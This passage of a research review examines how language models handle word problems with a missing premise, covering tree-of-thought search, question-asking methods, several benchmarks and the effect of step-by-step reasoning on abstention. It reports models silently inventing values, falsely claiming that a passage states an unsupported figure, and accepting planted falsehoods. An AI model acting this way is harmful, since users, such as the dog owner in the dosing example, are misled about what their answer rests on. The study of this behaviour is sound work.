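More branches would not necessarily help. Branches A and B give different ages for Trent, which is a clue that something is undetermined, but the algorithm compares their scores rather than their answers. If every branch assumed Quinn was 20, there would be no such clue. Sharon notes that models tend to produce similar options when they list several in one response. In statistical terms, Cai and colleagues say that extra sampling can reduce random variation without changing an error that all the samples share.

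### What a failed tree shows

If the textbook forward-chaining program stops without an answer, then no answer follows from the premises by its rules, because it has tried every rule that applies. A ToT program's failure is much weaker evidence that no answer follows. The generator proposes only a few of the possible next thoughts, and may propose different ones if it extends the same state again. Sharon explains that this breaks an assumption behind most proofs that a search will find a solution if there is one. In breadth-first search, the program also never returns to a state it has pruned, even if that state was the only one that led to the answer.

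The evaluator also introduces errors. In one of Yao and colleagues' crosswords, GPT-4 classified the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". It sometimes rated a word impossible when the crossword was already solved. Without pruning, the search found correct solutions to three crosswords that it had failed to solve with pruning, although it did worse overall.

So a failed tree search is weak evidence that a premise is missing. With its best settings, GPT-4's tree search failed on 26 percent of solvable games. Suppose, for illustration, that it fails on the same share of complete word problems and on every problem with a missing premise, and that one problem in ten has a missing premise. Out of 1,000 problems, it would fail on all 100 with a missing premise and on 234 of the 900 complete ones, so only about 30 percent of the failures would come from a missing premise.

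A tree does not always fail when a premise is missing. A branch that makes up Quinn's age still reaches a number and may get a high score, so the tree can seem to succeed. Trees can also fail on complete problems, so a tree's success or failure doesn't reliably show whether a premise is missing.

If every branch of the Trent problem stopped for the same reason, such as the lack of Quinn's age, that would point to missing information much more clearly than a set of unrelated dead ends. Yao and colleagues' crossword evaluator similarly looks at what the goal still requires, by judging whether each remaining clue can still be filled. But when it finds an impossible clue, the program prunes the state and tries another without reporting which clue was impossible.

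### Searching for a question

A tree can also consist of questions. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that CoT and ToT reason over the information given and have no signal for which question would reveal more. Their method, UoT, starts from a set of possible answers, such as the diseases a patient might have. The model proposes several questions and, for each one, simulates a positive and a negative reply, then further questions and replies a few steps ahead. Each point in the tree holds the possible answers still consistent with the replies leading to it.

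If a positive reply has probability *p*, the expected information gain from the question is

*IG* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

With logarithms to base 2, this is 1 bit when the two replies are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The method strengthens the preference for even splits, adds up the rewards along each simulated conversation, and asks the question with the highest expected total. Hu and colleagues tested it on 20 Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and troubleshooting. The method improved the success rate by an average of 38.1 percent over direct prompting.

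On the Trent problem, if Quinn could be any whole age from 1 to 100 with equal probability, asking whether Quinn is over 50 would gain 1 bit of information. Asking whether Jane is younger than Quinn would gain nothing, because that is already given. Information gain is a better standard than progress towards a number, but it only helps once the model is set to ask a question, and nothing prompts the model to ask if it has not detected that Quinn's age is missing. In its basic form, UoT also needs a list of possible answers.

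### AR-Bench: branching when the model can ask

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested ToT and UoT on AR-Bench, a collection of 6,040 puzzles that withhold necessary information and let the model ask for it. The model has 25 rounds of questions before it must answer. There are three tasks:

- In the detective cases, it questions five suspects, some of whom mislead it, and must name the murderer. The score is the percentage of correct names.
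- In the situation puzzles, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event, such as a letter from a man whom his family buried months ago. The score measures how closely the text of its explanation matches the true one.
- In the number game, it guesses a secret four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. The score is the percentage of numbers it gets exactly right.

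Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, played the suspects and judged the situation puzzles, while a simple program gave feedback on the guesses. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Qwen 2.5, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They tried ToT on two of the Llama models and UoT on the smaller of the two. In the table, "plain" means the prompt contained no worked examples.

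| Model and method | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worked examples | 32 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToT | 45 | 53 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UoT | 10 | 33 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain | 40 | 54 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, worked examples | 61 | 67 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ToT | 40 | 52 | 14 |
| QwQ-32B, plain | 57 | 49 | 1 |
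| GPT-4o, plain | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| Undergraduates | 80 | 67 | 100 |

Each task had only 100 test puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. ToT helped the smaller Llama model on the detective cases and situation puzzles, but it helped the larger one only in the number game, and only modestly. On the other two tasks, the larger model did much better with worked examples and no tree than with ToT. The human trial was small, but the gap between people and models in the number game is large enough to take seriously. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones ask questions.

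Zhou and colleagues attribute ToT's poor results to weak questions and unreliable verifiers (their term for evaluators). The questions were often vague, such as asking a suspect "Did you notice anything unusual?", or covered information the model already had. To measure question quality, the researchers listed the key facts needed to solve each puzzle and counted how many the model's questions had uncovered. Even GPT-4o, the best of the five models for which they report this measure, had uncovered only 51 percent in the detective cases and 44 percent in the situation puzzles after 25 rounds. A search gains little by choosing among such questions, just as no evaluator could make up for Chen and colleagues' small generator.

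The verifiers chose one of three candidate questions in each round. In the detective cases, Llama-3.1-405B picked the most promising one. In the situation puzzles, a rule ranked questions answered "yes" first, "no" second and "unknown" last. In the number game, the verifier chose the guess with the most correct digits. These last two rules use the replies, so the search could compare three replies before it kept one, which should have been an advantage over plain prompting.

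But both rules reward closeness to the solution rather than information. The number game starts with 5,040 possibilities. A first guess with no correct digits reduces them to 360, because the secret number must then use the other six digits. A first guess with one correct digit in the wrong place leaves 1,440, yet the rule ranks it higher. An evaluator that scores 22 above "*q* + 2" makes a similar mistake, because it rewards what looks like an answer over the information the model has gained.

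UoT, which does measure information, scored below plain prompting on two tasks and solved only one puzzle in the number game. Zhou and colleagues explain that UoT relies on listing the possible answers and ruling them out. The number game has thousands of possible answers, the situation puzzles have an unlimited number, and misleading suspects are hard to rule out. Zhou and colleagues also simulated only one turn ahead, although UoT is designed to look several steps ahead.

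AR-Bench does not measure how often a model fabricates a premise in a single reply. Its puzzles are incomplete by design, and the model is instructed to ask questions, so it does not have to discover that anything is missing. Zhou and colleagues came closer to measuring fabrication when they found unsupported assumptions in 90 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to the situation puzzles and 72 percent of GPT-4o's. But players of situation puzzles are meant to invent an explanation, and the models had to give one after their last question, so these figures do not show how often a model would make up Quinn's age.

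### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have tested ToT on missing-premise problems that a model must answer in one reply. Liu and colleagues make the claim about ToT, but their experiments compare models with and without RT-ICA, the researchers' own backward-reasoning prompt. Fan and colleagues compare reasoning models with non-reasoning models, but don't compare chain-of-thought with tree-of-thought prompting.

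Researchers could test whether branching helps with missing premises by using the 274 human-checked problems from Tong and colleagues. Tong and colleagues also have a scheme that separates silent invention from stated assumptions, abstention, conditional answers and requests for the missing premise. Researchers could run one model on these problems and their complete versions, with a single chain and with a tree, and allow both the same amount of text. They would need to classify the discarded branches as well as the winning one to see whether the generator failed to detect the gap or the evaluator discarded the right response.

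A second comparison could test the cause more directly by keeping the generator as it is and changing only the required format and the evaluator's standard, so that "*q* + 2" and "Quinn's age is missing" count as finished answers. If the fabricated ages then mostly disappeared from the final answers, the forward direction could not be the main cause, since the branches would still work forward. If they remained because no branch mentioned the gap, the problem would be in the generator, but the experiment would not show whether its direction or its training caused it.

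## What do models write in place of the missing premise?

Tong and colleagues sort replies to missing-premise problems into five types. For each type, the table gives an invented reply to the Trent problem without Quinn's age.

| Type | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "Jane is 17, so Trent is 22." |
| Explicit assumption | "The problem doesn't give Quinn's age, so I'll assume Quinn is 20. Then Trent is 22." |
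| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to find Trent's age." |
| Conditional answer | "If Quinn is *q* years old, Trent is *q* + 2." |
| Asking for the premise | "How old is Quinn?" |

Tong and colleagues use "abstention" only for a plain refusal, although a model that asks for Quinn's age also declines to give a definite answer. They label each reply by how it ends, so a reply that mentions the missing premise and then settles on a number still counts as an assumption or a silent hallucination.

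The remaining premises imply that if Quinn is 20, then Trent is 22. A conditional answer covers every age Quinn could be. An answer with an explicit assumption covers only one, but a reader who knows Quinn's real age can redo the sum. An answer with a silent hallucination leaves out the "if", so the reader can't tell that 22 depends on a guess.

### How an invented value reaches the answer

In one of Tong and colleagues' problems, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, and the task is to find how many she got right. In the original version, a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. The rewritten version states only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. In the reply Tong and colleagues describe, the model makes up point values and gives a number.

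Suppose a model writes that a correct answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 7. If *c* is the number of correct answers, then 4*c* − 7(10 − *c*) = 29, so 11*c* = 99 and *c* = 9. With the original values, 5*c* − 2(10 − *c*) = 29, so 7*c* = 49 and *c* = 7. The algebra is right both times, so checking whether each line follows from the one before won't reveal that the first calculation starts from the wrong values. To find that error, a reader would have to look for the 4 and the 7 in the problem.

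Models often fail to catch a wrong number once it is in the chain. Madiraju gave Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, chains of thought with one intermediate number either deleted or replaced by a wrong one. When the number came late in the chain, the model still reached the correct answer 97.9 percent of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5 percent after a replacement. For numbers early in the chain, the figures were 41.6 and 18.6 percent. The model flagged the wrong number in only 34 percent of cases, although checking against the problem would have exposed it. Such a check would not expose the invented 4 and 7 in the contest, because nothing in the problem contradicts them.

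A second model acting as a judge may not help much. Madiraju also inserted made-up supporting facts into worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. The three smaller models rejected between 1 and 21 percent of these solutions, and the largest, with 26 billion parameters, rejected 29 percent. The wording of the question may partly explain these low rates, since an answer can follow from a made-up fact. All four models also accepted at least 78 percent of solutions from which he had deleted a necessary step. Madiraju points out that accepting them is defensible when a reader can work out the missing step. But when Quinn's age is missing, no reader could work out the step needed before "Jane is 17".

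### What the chains look like

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in small models. The model writes something like "we need to know", then "let us assume", and then reasons at length from the assumed value.

One of their examples shows that a model can also fill a gap by changing the question. The problem divides an unspecified integer once by 3 and once by 5, and asks for the sum of the two remainders. The sum depends on the integer, since 7 gives 1 + 2 = 3 and 8 gives 2 + 3 = 5. The prompt told the model to write "insufficient information" if something was missing. Rather than do that or invent an integer, the model added together every possible remainder for both divisors. It answered 15, although the remainders it listed add up to 13. When told that 15 was incorrect, it gave the same answer again.

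Some models also cite a source falsely. Madiraju used passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and added a figure to the question that the passage didn't support, such as the number of charters the Normans recorded each year. Some replies introduced that figure with "The passage states", which could mislead a reader trying to find out where the number came from.

In multiple-choice questions, a model may assume a missing premise without writing it down. *RealFin* (2026) removes a necessary condition from finance questions. No option then follows from the remaining conditions, but models often choose one that would be true for some value of the missing condition. Accuracy fell sharply when "None of the above" was made the correct choice. *RealFin* concludes that many of the earlier correct answers came from silently assuming the missing condition.

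### The Missing-Premise Benchmark

Tong and colleagues also built the Missing-Premise Benchmark (MPB), a set of 274 mathematical, logical and everyday word problems. They had a model split complete problems into background, conditions and question, and draw each solution as a graph leading from the conditions, through the intermediate results, to the answer. The graph shows which conditions the answer depends on. The model then changed one of those conditions and rewrote the problem to read naturally. Automatic checks removed faulty or implausible problems, and three experts with graduate degrees verified the rest.

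The scores cover six ways of breaking a problem:

| Change | Complete version | Broken version |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a relationship | Rekha sits between Shalini and Neetu | Rekha sits with Shalini and Neetu |
| Make a relationship vague | A man is the son of Jayant's wife's father | He belongs to the father's extended family |
| Remove a number | Correct answers earn 5 points and wrong ones lose 2 | Correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them |
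| Swap in an unrelated item | An equation contains *b* and *c* | It contains *b* and *z*, but the question is still about *b* and *c* |
| Replace a condition with an irrelevant one | Raja does not use white | Raja does not use white when it is raining |
| Narrow a condition | A definition covers every positive integer | It covers only those below 10, but the question applies it to 11 |

Not all of these examples fit the strict definition of a missing-premise problem, in which one premise is missing. The seating puzzle about Rekha is also missing two other conditions. The *z* looks like a misprint for *c*, and a model that reads it that way is correcting a typo rather than making up a fact. Many readers would also apply the narrowed definition to 11 without hesitation. A careful reply would mention the correction or the extension, but omitting this seems less serious than making up Quinn's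 age.

To score a model, GPT-5 assigns each reply to one of the five types. A silent hallucination scores 0, an explicit assumption 25, an abstention 50, a conditional answer 75 and a request for the premise 100. The model's Behavior Score is the average. Human experts agreed with about 98 percent of GPT-5's labels on a sample of its own replies and 95 percent on a sample from Qwen3-235B.

The last column of the table is calculated from the scores. Any reply without a definite answer scores at least 50, so if a model averages 20, at most 40 percent of its replies can have lacked a definite answer. The other 60 percent or more must have been silent hallucinations or explicit assumptions.

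| Model | Mode | Behavior Score | Definite answers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not stated | 20.07 | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct | 12.32 | 75% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 9.76 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct | 8.03 | 84% |
| Qwen-Plus | Reasoning | 7.48 | 85% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Reasoning | 7.12 | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 6.75 | 87% |
| Qwen-Plus | Direct | 6.66 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 6.20 | 88% |
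| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Direct | 5.57 | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct | 4.11 | 92% |

The average does not show how many of those definite answers came with a stated assumption. A model could score 20 by asking for the premise on a fifth of the problems and hallucinating silently on the rest, or by stating an assumption on four fifths and never asking. Only very low averages give a clear answer. Any reply other than a silent hallucination scores at least 25, so Llama-3.3-70B's average of 4.11 means that at least 84 percent of its replies were silent hallucinations.

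Tong and colleagues chose the ranking. They say the values express an order of preference, with requests for the premise at the top because they do most to obtain the missing information. Every scored problem lacks a premise, so a program that always replied "There isn't enough information" would score 50, more than twice GPT-5's score. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can tell an incomplete problem from a complete one.

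According to Tong and colleagues, several models do better when a number is missing or a relationship has become vague, while narrowed and irrelevant conditions remain difficult. This is plausible because a narrowed condition still looks complete. But their published breakdown supports it only weakly, because GPT-5's overall score is higher than all six of its scores for the separate types of change, which could not happen if those were averages on the same scale.

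All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *RPCBench*, by Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), tests newer models on a different task, recommending films, books, news, local businesses or sports goods. The model sees the user's history and information about the items, and each of the 4,623 requests has a faulty premise. For example, one user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the data do not include type size. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the fault in 58 to 60 percent of requests. Across all eleven models tested, requests that left out necessary information were the hardest.

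Serious fabrication was much less common than failure to notice the missing premise. It occurred in 3.9 percent of GPT-5.5's replies, 7.6 percent of Gemini's and 13.2 percent of Claude's. A model can miss a gap without inventing a fact to fill it. For example, it can recommend a book without mentioning the type size, and the user may then assume that the book meets the request. A word problem that requires a number is harder to answer this way.

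### When a stated assumption is reasonable

MPB gives a stated assumption half the score of a plain refusal, but in the contest problem the assumption can be the better reply. If the points are whole numbers no greater than 10, and a wrong answer loses fewer points than a correct one gains, Olivia can score 29 only if a correct answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she must have got seven questions right. These conditions are not in the problem, but most contests probably satisfy them. A reply that stated them and answered 7 would be more informative than a refusal. With *a* points for a correct answer and *b* off for a wrong one, the conditional answer is (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is not much use to someone who knows neither value.

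There is no similar reason to assume that Quinn is 20 in the Trent problem. Each year added to the assumed age adds a year to the answer, and "Quinn's age plus 2" is just as short as a number, so the conditional answer is clearly better.

The harm a mistake could do matters too. In the example of the dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, a model might assume that the dog weighs 20 kg and answer 100 mg, which is four times the prescribed dose for a 5 kg dog. Stating the assumption helps only if the owner reads it. If the model answers "multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5" instead, there is no assumed dose for the owner to copy by mistake.

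Whether a model should accept a premise also depends on who supplied it. Users are entitled to tell a model to suppose that a price is $3. Madiraju is more concerned about premises that come from a search result, a software tool or another AI agent, which have no such authority. If a model accepts a price from one of these without comment, the user may never learn that the price was an assumption.

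### Logic problems with the answer "unknown"

In some logic tests, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given the premises. "Unknown" means that the premises prove neither the statement nor its opposite. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this format for invented board games. The rules can conflict, and the problem gives their order of priority. Some problems also require knowledge that the text leaves out. For example, a rule might apply if the dog is in Canada, but the text gives only its city, Montreal. The model is supposed to supply the fact that Montreal is in Canada.

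In one example, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, assumed a fact that it should have treated as unknown. The question was whether a vampire disarms a bulldog. Under one rule, it does if it has more money than the shark and the bee combined. The shark had $48 and the bee had $9, but the problem didn't include the vampire's amount. Under a lower-ranking rule, the vampire does not disarm the bulldog if any animal leaves the liger's houses, and the dragon had done so. The first rule could not be applied without the vampire's amount, so the correct answer was no. The model began "Since the vampire has more money than the shark and the bee combined" and answered yes.

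A model can know from general knowledge that Montreal is in Canada, but not how much money the vampire has. The invented claim is also the condition that would make the higher-ranking rule apply. A forward-chaining program would have left that rule unused. The model instead stated the condition as fact, which looks more like an attempt to make the rule apply than an inference from the premises.

Kazemi and colleagues tuned a smaller version of PaLM for the task. As the proofs became longer, its correct "unknown" answers fell from 268 to 2, out of about 333 such problems each time. They suggest that the model could not check every possible proof in the harder problems, so it started on one that might not work. They also note that a natural chain of thought for an "unknown" answer is hard to write as a worked example, since there is no proof to show.

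By 2026, the best models had almost solved this kind of problem. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, generated 2,880 logic problems with up to 20 levels of reasoning. The correct answer to a third of them was "unknown". The table also shows how often each model said "unknown" when the statement was actually false.

| Model | Correct on "unknown" problems | Wrongly said "unknown" on false statements |
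|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 92.0% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 83.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 30.0% |

A model may answer "unknown" because the premises don't settle the question, or because it failed to work out the answer from them. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) calls the first a genuine unknown and the second an epistemic unknown. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 92 percent on problems whose correct answer was "unknown", but it also answered "unknown" to most of the false statements, so the score is not evidence that it recognised missing information. With reasoning on, it seldom made that mistake, evidently because working through the steps helped it tell the two cases apart.

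These results look far better than the MPB scores, but the logic test used newer models and its instructions listed "unknown" as one of three answers, while MPB's problems look like ordinary exercises that have a solution. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference matters, but it does show that models can work through a chain of steps and still report that the premises don't determine the answer.

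One error that Zheng and colleagues print shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a fabricated premise. The model was given a premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and had to decide whether it followed that no natural number is a Mersenne number (1 less than a power of 2). DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned that Mersenne numbers are odd, so none could exist if every number were even, and answered "true". The expected answer was "unknown", because the model was supposed to use only the stated premises. But the definition it brought in is correct, and readers are expected to use such knowledge in ordinary word problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 ignored the limits of the task, whereas PaLM made up a fact about the vampire.

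### When the fabricated premise is already in the prompt

A fabricated premise can outlast the reply that introduced it. If one AI system passes its output to another, the second may find the invention in its prompt and treat it as given. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests a related situation with 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The researchers gave each question one truthful piece of context and several versions containing a planted falsehood, which made 4,820 test items in all. They ran 18 models on them and classified the replies by what the model did with the falsehood, whether or not its final answer was correct:

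| Model | Accepted it | Worked around it | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 55.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.6% | 42.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.2% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.3% | 34.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1% | 60.3% | 7.6% |

Correcting the falsehood did not guarantee a correct answer. Qwen3-235B corrected it in 39.1 percent of its replies, but both corrected it and answered correctly in only 24.9 percent, the highest rate of any model. Eleven of the 18 models did both in fewer than 10 percent of replies.

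Models were on average 7.7 percentage points less accurate with the false context than with the truthful one. GPT-5.2 lost the most, falling from 61.6 to 44.7 percent. Because the comparison is with truthful context rather than none, part of the difference may come from losing helpful information. The researchers report that larger models lose more accuracy even though they correct more falsehoods. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss grew from 4.0 points for the smallest model to 8.0 for the largest. But the largest model was about twice as accurate with the truthful context, so both lost roughly the same proportion of their correct answers. In the Qwen3 family, that proportion grew with size, from about 5 to 19 percent.

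The planted statements were false, not just unsupported, so a model could use subject knowledge to detect them. It could not detect an invented age for Quinn this way. The planted statements most similar to an invented age were those that misreported the conditions of the task, and these reduced accuracy the most. Models kept about 98 percent of their accuracy when the statements came from outdated scientific theories.

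## Does reasoning step by step make the failure more common?

Many models that fabricate premises write out their reasoning first, but that doesn't show that the steps cause the failure. Researchers have made three comparisons that bear on the question, and discussions often conflate them. They have given one model the same problems with and without a CoT prompt, varied how much a single model reasons, and compared reasoning models with instruct models, which have learned to follow instructions but have had no extra training in reasoning. The first two comparisons keep the model the same. The third doesn't, so a difference between the models could come from what the extra training taught rather than from working in steps.

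### With and without a CoT prompt

Li and colleagues built QuestBench, their multiple-choice test of asking the right question, from four sets of problems:

- Logic-Q gives rules and facts about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The task is to decide whether Alice has some other property, and one more fact would settle it.
- Planning-Q asks for the shortest series of moves that rearranges some blocks, but shows only part of the starting arrangement. A typical question on the list is whether block d is on block b. Some of these problems are solvable as they stand, and the right choice is then "No questions needed".
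- GSM-Q consists of grade-school word problems that lack one necessary number.
- GSME-Q presents problems of the same kind as equations.

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model picked a right question, first without and then with a CoT prompt.

| Model | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | GSM-Q | GSME-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 → 36.8 | 7.5 → 34.0 | 91.3 → 91.0 | 94.7 → 74.2 |
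| GPT-4o | 27.4 → 31.6 | 24.5 → 16.4 | 86.8 → 92.0 | 96.7 → 99.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1 → 29.2 | 19.8 → 21.3 | 77.8 → 79.2 | 48.3 → 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 → 24.6 | 14.4 → 10.3 | 41.0 → 36.5 | 75.5 → 57.0 |

Li and colleagues tested eight models with and without the CoT prompt, which raised 21 of the 32 scores and lowered 11. The changes follow no simple pattern. On the block problems, the prompt more than quadrupled Claude's score and cut GPT-4o's by a third. On the equations, Claude's score fell 20 points while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose 48. GSME-Q has only 151 problems, but Claude's drop amounts to 31 of them, too many to attribute to chance. Swings that large on simple equations may partly reflect how the models handled the list of options rather than how well they reasoned.

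No model reached 50 percent on Logic-Q or Planning-Q, with or without CoT. A simple program that searched systematically, up to ten steps deep, got 99.8 percent on Logic-Q and 93.9 percent on Planning-Q.

To test whether the models chose the wrong question because they couldn't solve the problems even with all the facts, Li and colleagues restored a missing fact and asked for the solution. With a CoT prompt, Claude solved at least one completed version of 5,176 of the 7,500 Planning-Q problems. It picked the right question on 43.4 percent of those, compared with 34.0 percent of the whole set. GPT-4o solved 1,339 and picked the right question on 35.7 percent of them. Being able to solve the complete problem helped, but both models still chose wrongly on more than half of the problems they could solve.

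Li and colleagues report an even stronger result for Logic-Q, where leaving out the problems a model could not solve made almost no difference. But that check is weak, because the answers are only "true" or "false" and a model passed if it got at least one completed version of a problem right. Gemma 2 2B, a tiny model, passed on 1,101 of 1,150 problems but picked the right question on almost none of them. It probably passed many of them by guessing.

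Picking a question from a list shows whether a model can find a gap once someone has pointed it towards one. In another experiment, closer to the failure at issue, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve each one or reply "not sure". The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall both when a model answers an incomplete problem and when it says "not sure" about a complete one. The last row shows what a program would score by choosing the right number of problems at random and labelling them "not sure".

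| Model | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | GSM-Q | GSME-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 → 59 | 11 → 15 | 60 → 68 | 65 → 97 |
| GPT-4o | 36 → 46 | 1 → 0 | 61 → 63 | 30 → 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47 → 53 | 10 → 4 | 55 → 65 | 12 → 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 → 62 | 1 → 1 | 37 → 29 | 22 → 12 |
| Random labels | 42 | 42 | 50 | 43 |

Here CoT mostly helped, raising 24 of the 32 scores and lowering 7. On the equations, seven of the eight models scored below the random program without CoT. With CoT, every model scored above it except Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the only reasoning model in the group, which reasons with or without the prompt. On Planning-Q, CoT made little difference because the models hardly ever said "not sure". Without CoT, GPT-4o said it on 0.7 percent of the problems, although 41.8 percent were incomplete.

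On the equations, the CoT prompt took several models from very poor to good at judging completeness. If working in steps hid missing premises, the prompt should have lowered these scores. This evidence is limited because the prompt offered "not sure" as an acceptable reply, which ordinary questions don't do, and because a CoT prompt doesn't fix the direction of the reasoning, so some models may have worked back from the unknown quantity.

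Li and colleagues also found that noticing that something is missing and knowing what is missing are largely separate abilities. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 across the sets, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together.

### More or less reasoning in the same model

Kirichenko and colleagues limited the reasoning of s1.1, a reasoning model built from the instruct model Qwen 2.5 32B, to 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens (small pieces of text), then made it answer. They used four sets of mathematics and science questions, each with answerable and unanswerable versions. As the limit rose, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it abstained less often on UMWP, a set of word problems edited to be unanswerable. On GSM8K-Abstain, where the researchers had deleted everything before the final question, the extra reasoning did not improve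 abstention.

Some of the abstentions that disappeared at longer limits may have occurred only because s1.1 had to stop before it finished reasoning. Its lower accuracy at short limits shows that it often had not finished. The drop in abstentions is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that longer reasoning makes a model less likely to abstain.

Other models gave less clear results. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, another reasoning model, longer limits lowered abstention on two of the four sets. On the two sets of word problems, it usually stopped well before the limit, often within 512 tokens, so the limit had little effect. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 63, 78 and 60 percent of unanswerable science questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, respectively, with no clear trend. On the mathematics sets, the effort setting changed the abstention rate by at most 3 percentage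 points. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the setting works.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, found the opposite of the result for s1.1. Their benchmark contains more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They made these by recombining parts of real ones and checking that the results did not occur in a very large collection of text. A model should recognise that it knows of no such thing. Questions about these terms differ from missing-premise problems because they falsely assume that the thing exists. The user has left nothing out, and no further detail would make the question answerable.

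The table shows how often OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave information about invented terms instead of abstaining.

| Question | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does the term exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| Where was it discovered? | 72.7% | 43.9% |

More reasoning reduced fabrication for every type of question, including those with invented names. However, Jung and Gonen counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often hit its length limit before reaching one. If this happened more often on the hardest questions, leaving out those replies would make medium effort look better than it was.

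In this table, the wording of the question affects the failure rate far more than the amount of reasoning does. At low effort, the model was seldom wrong when asked whether a term existed, but it made something up nearly three times in four when the question assumed a discovery and asked where it was made. The model was evidently able to identify the term as doubtful in both cases, but did so mainly when the question raised the doubt.

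A larger experiment of this kind covers false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They gave these requests to six models, first with reasoning off or at its minimum, then with it on. A correct reply disagrees with a false claim and takes neither side on a mixed claim, which is partly true. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for both types of claim.

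| Model | False claims | Mixed claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.1 → 58.1 | 25.7 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.7 → 67.2 | 6.7 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7 → 66.3 | 5.1 → 7.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 → 68.3 | 22.1 → 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 → 73.2 | 18.5 → 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 → 73.7 | 4.4 → 3.9 |

Reasoning made all six models better at rejecting false claims, but it also made them more likely to take a side, and four of the six became worse on mixed claims. This may help explain why studies of reasoning and reliability disagree. Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict can help a model that should contradict the user, but the push towards a verdict does harm when the model should withhold one. Missing-premise problems are like mixed claims in this respect, although nothing is missing from a mixed claim, and a model with the relevant knowledge can say which part is true.

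The researchers also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B supported a false claim after reasoning. About 12 percent contained fabricated evidence, almost all of it in response to requests for an article or report. As with the invented terms, the models fabricated most when the request gave them the least opportunity to object.

The most favourable evidence for reasoning comes from Zheng and colleagues' logic problems, where it helped GPT-5.4 tell false statements from unknown ones. So within a single model, more reasoning sometimes makes unsupported answers more common and sometimes less common, depending on the task and on whether the prompt allows an answer other than a verdict or a number.

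### Reasoning models and instruct models

The evidence against reasoning models is stronger and more consistent. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Their best-known result is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24 percent on average. That figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the instruct models they were built from. The table shows both pairs and two versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Accuracy is the percentage of answerable questions a model got right, and abstention is the percentage of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

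| Model | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78 | 66 |
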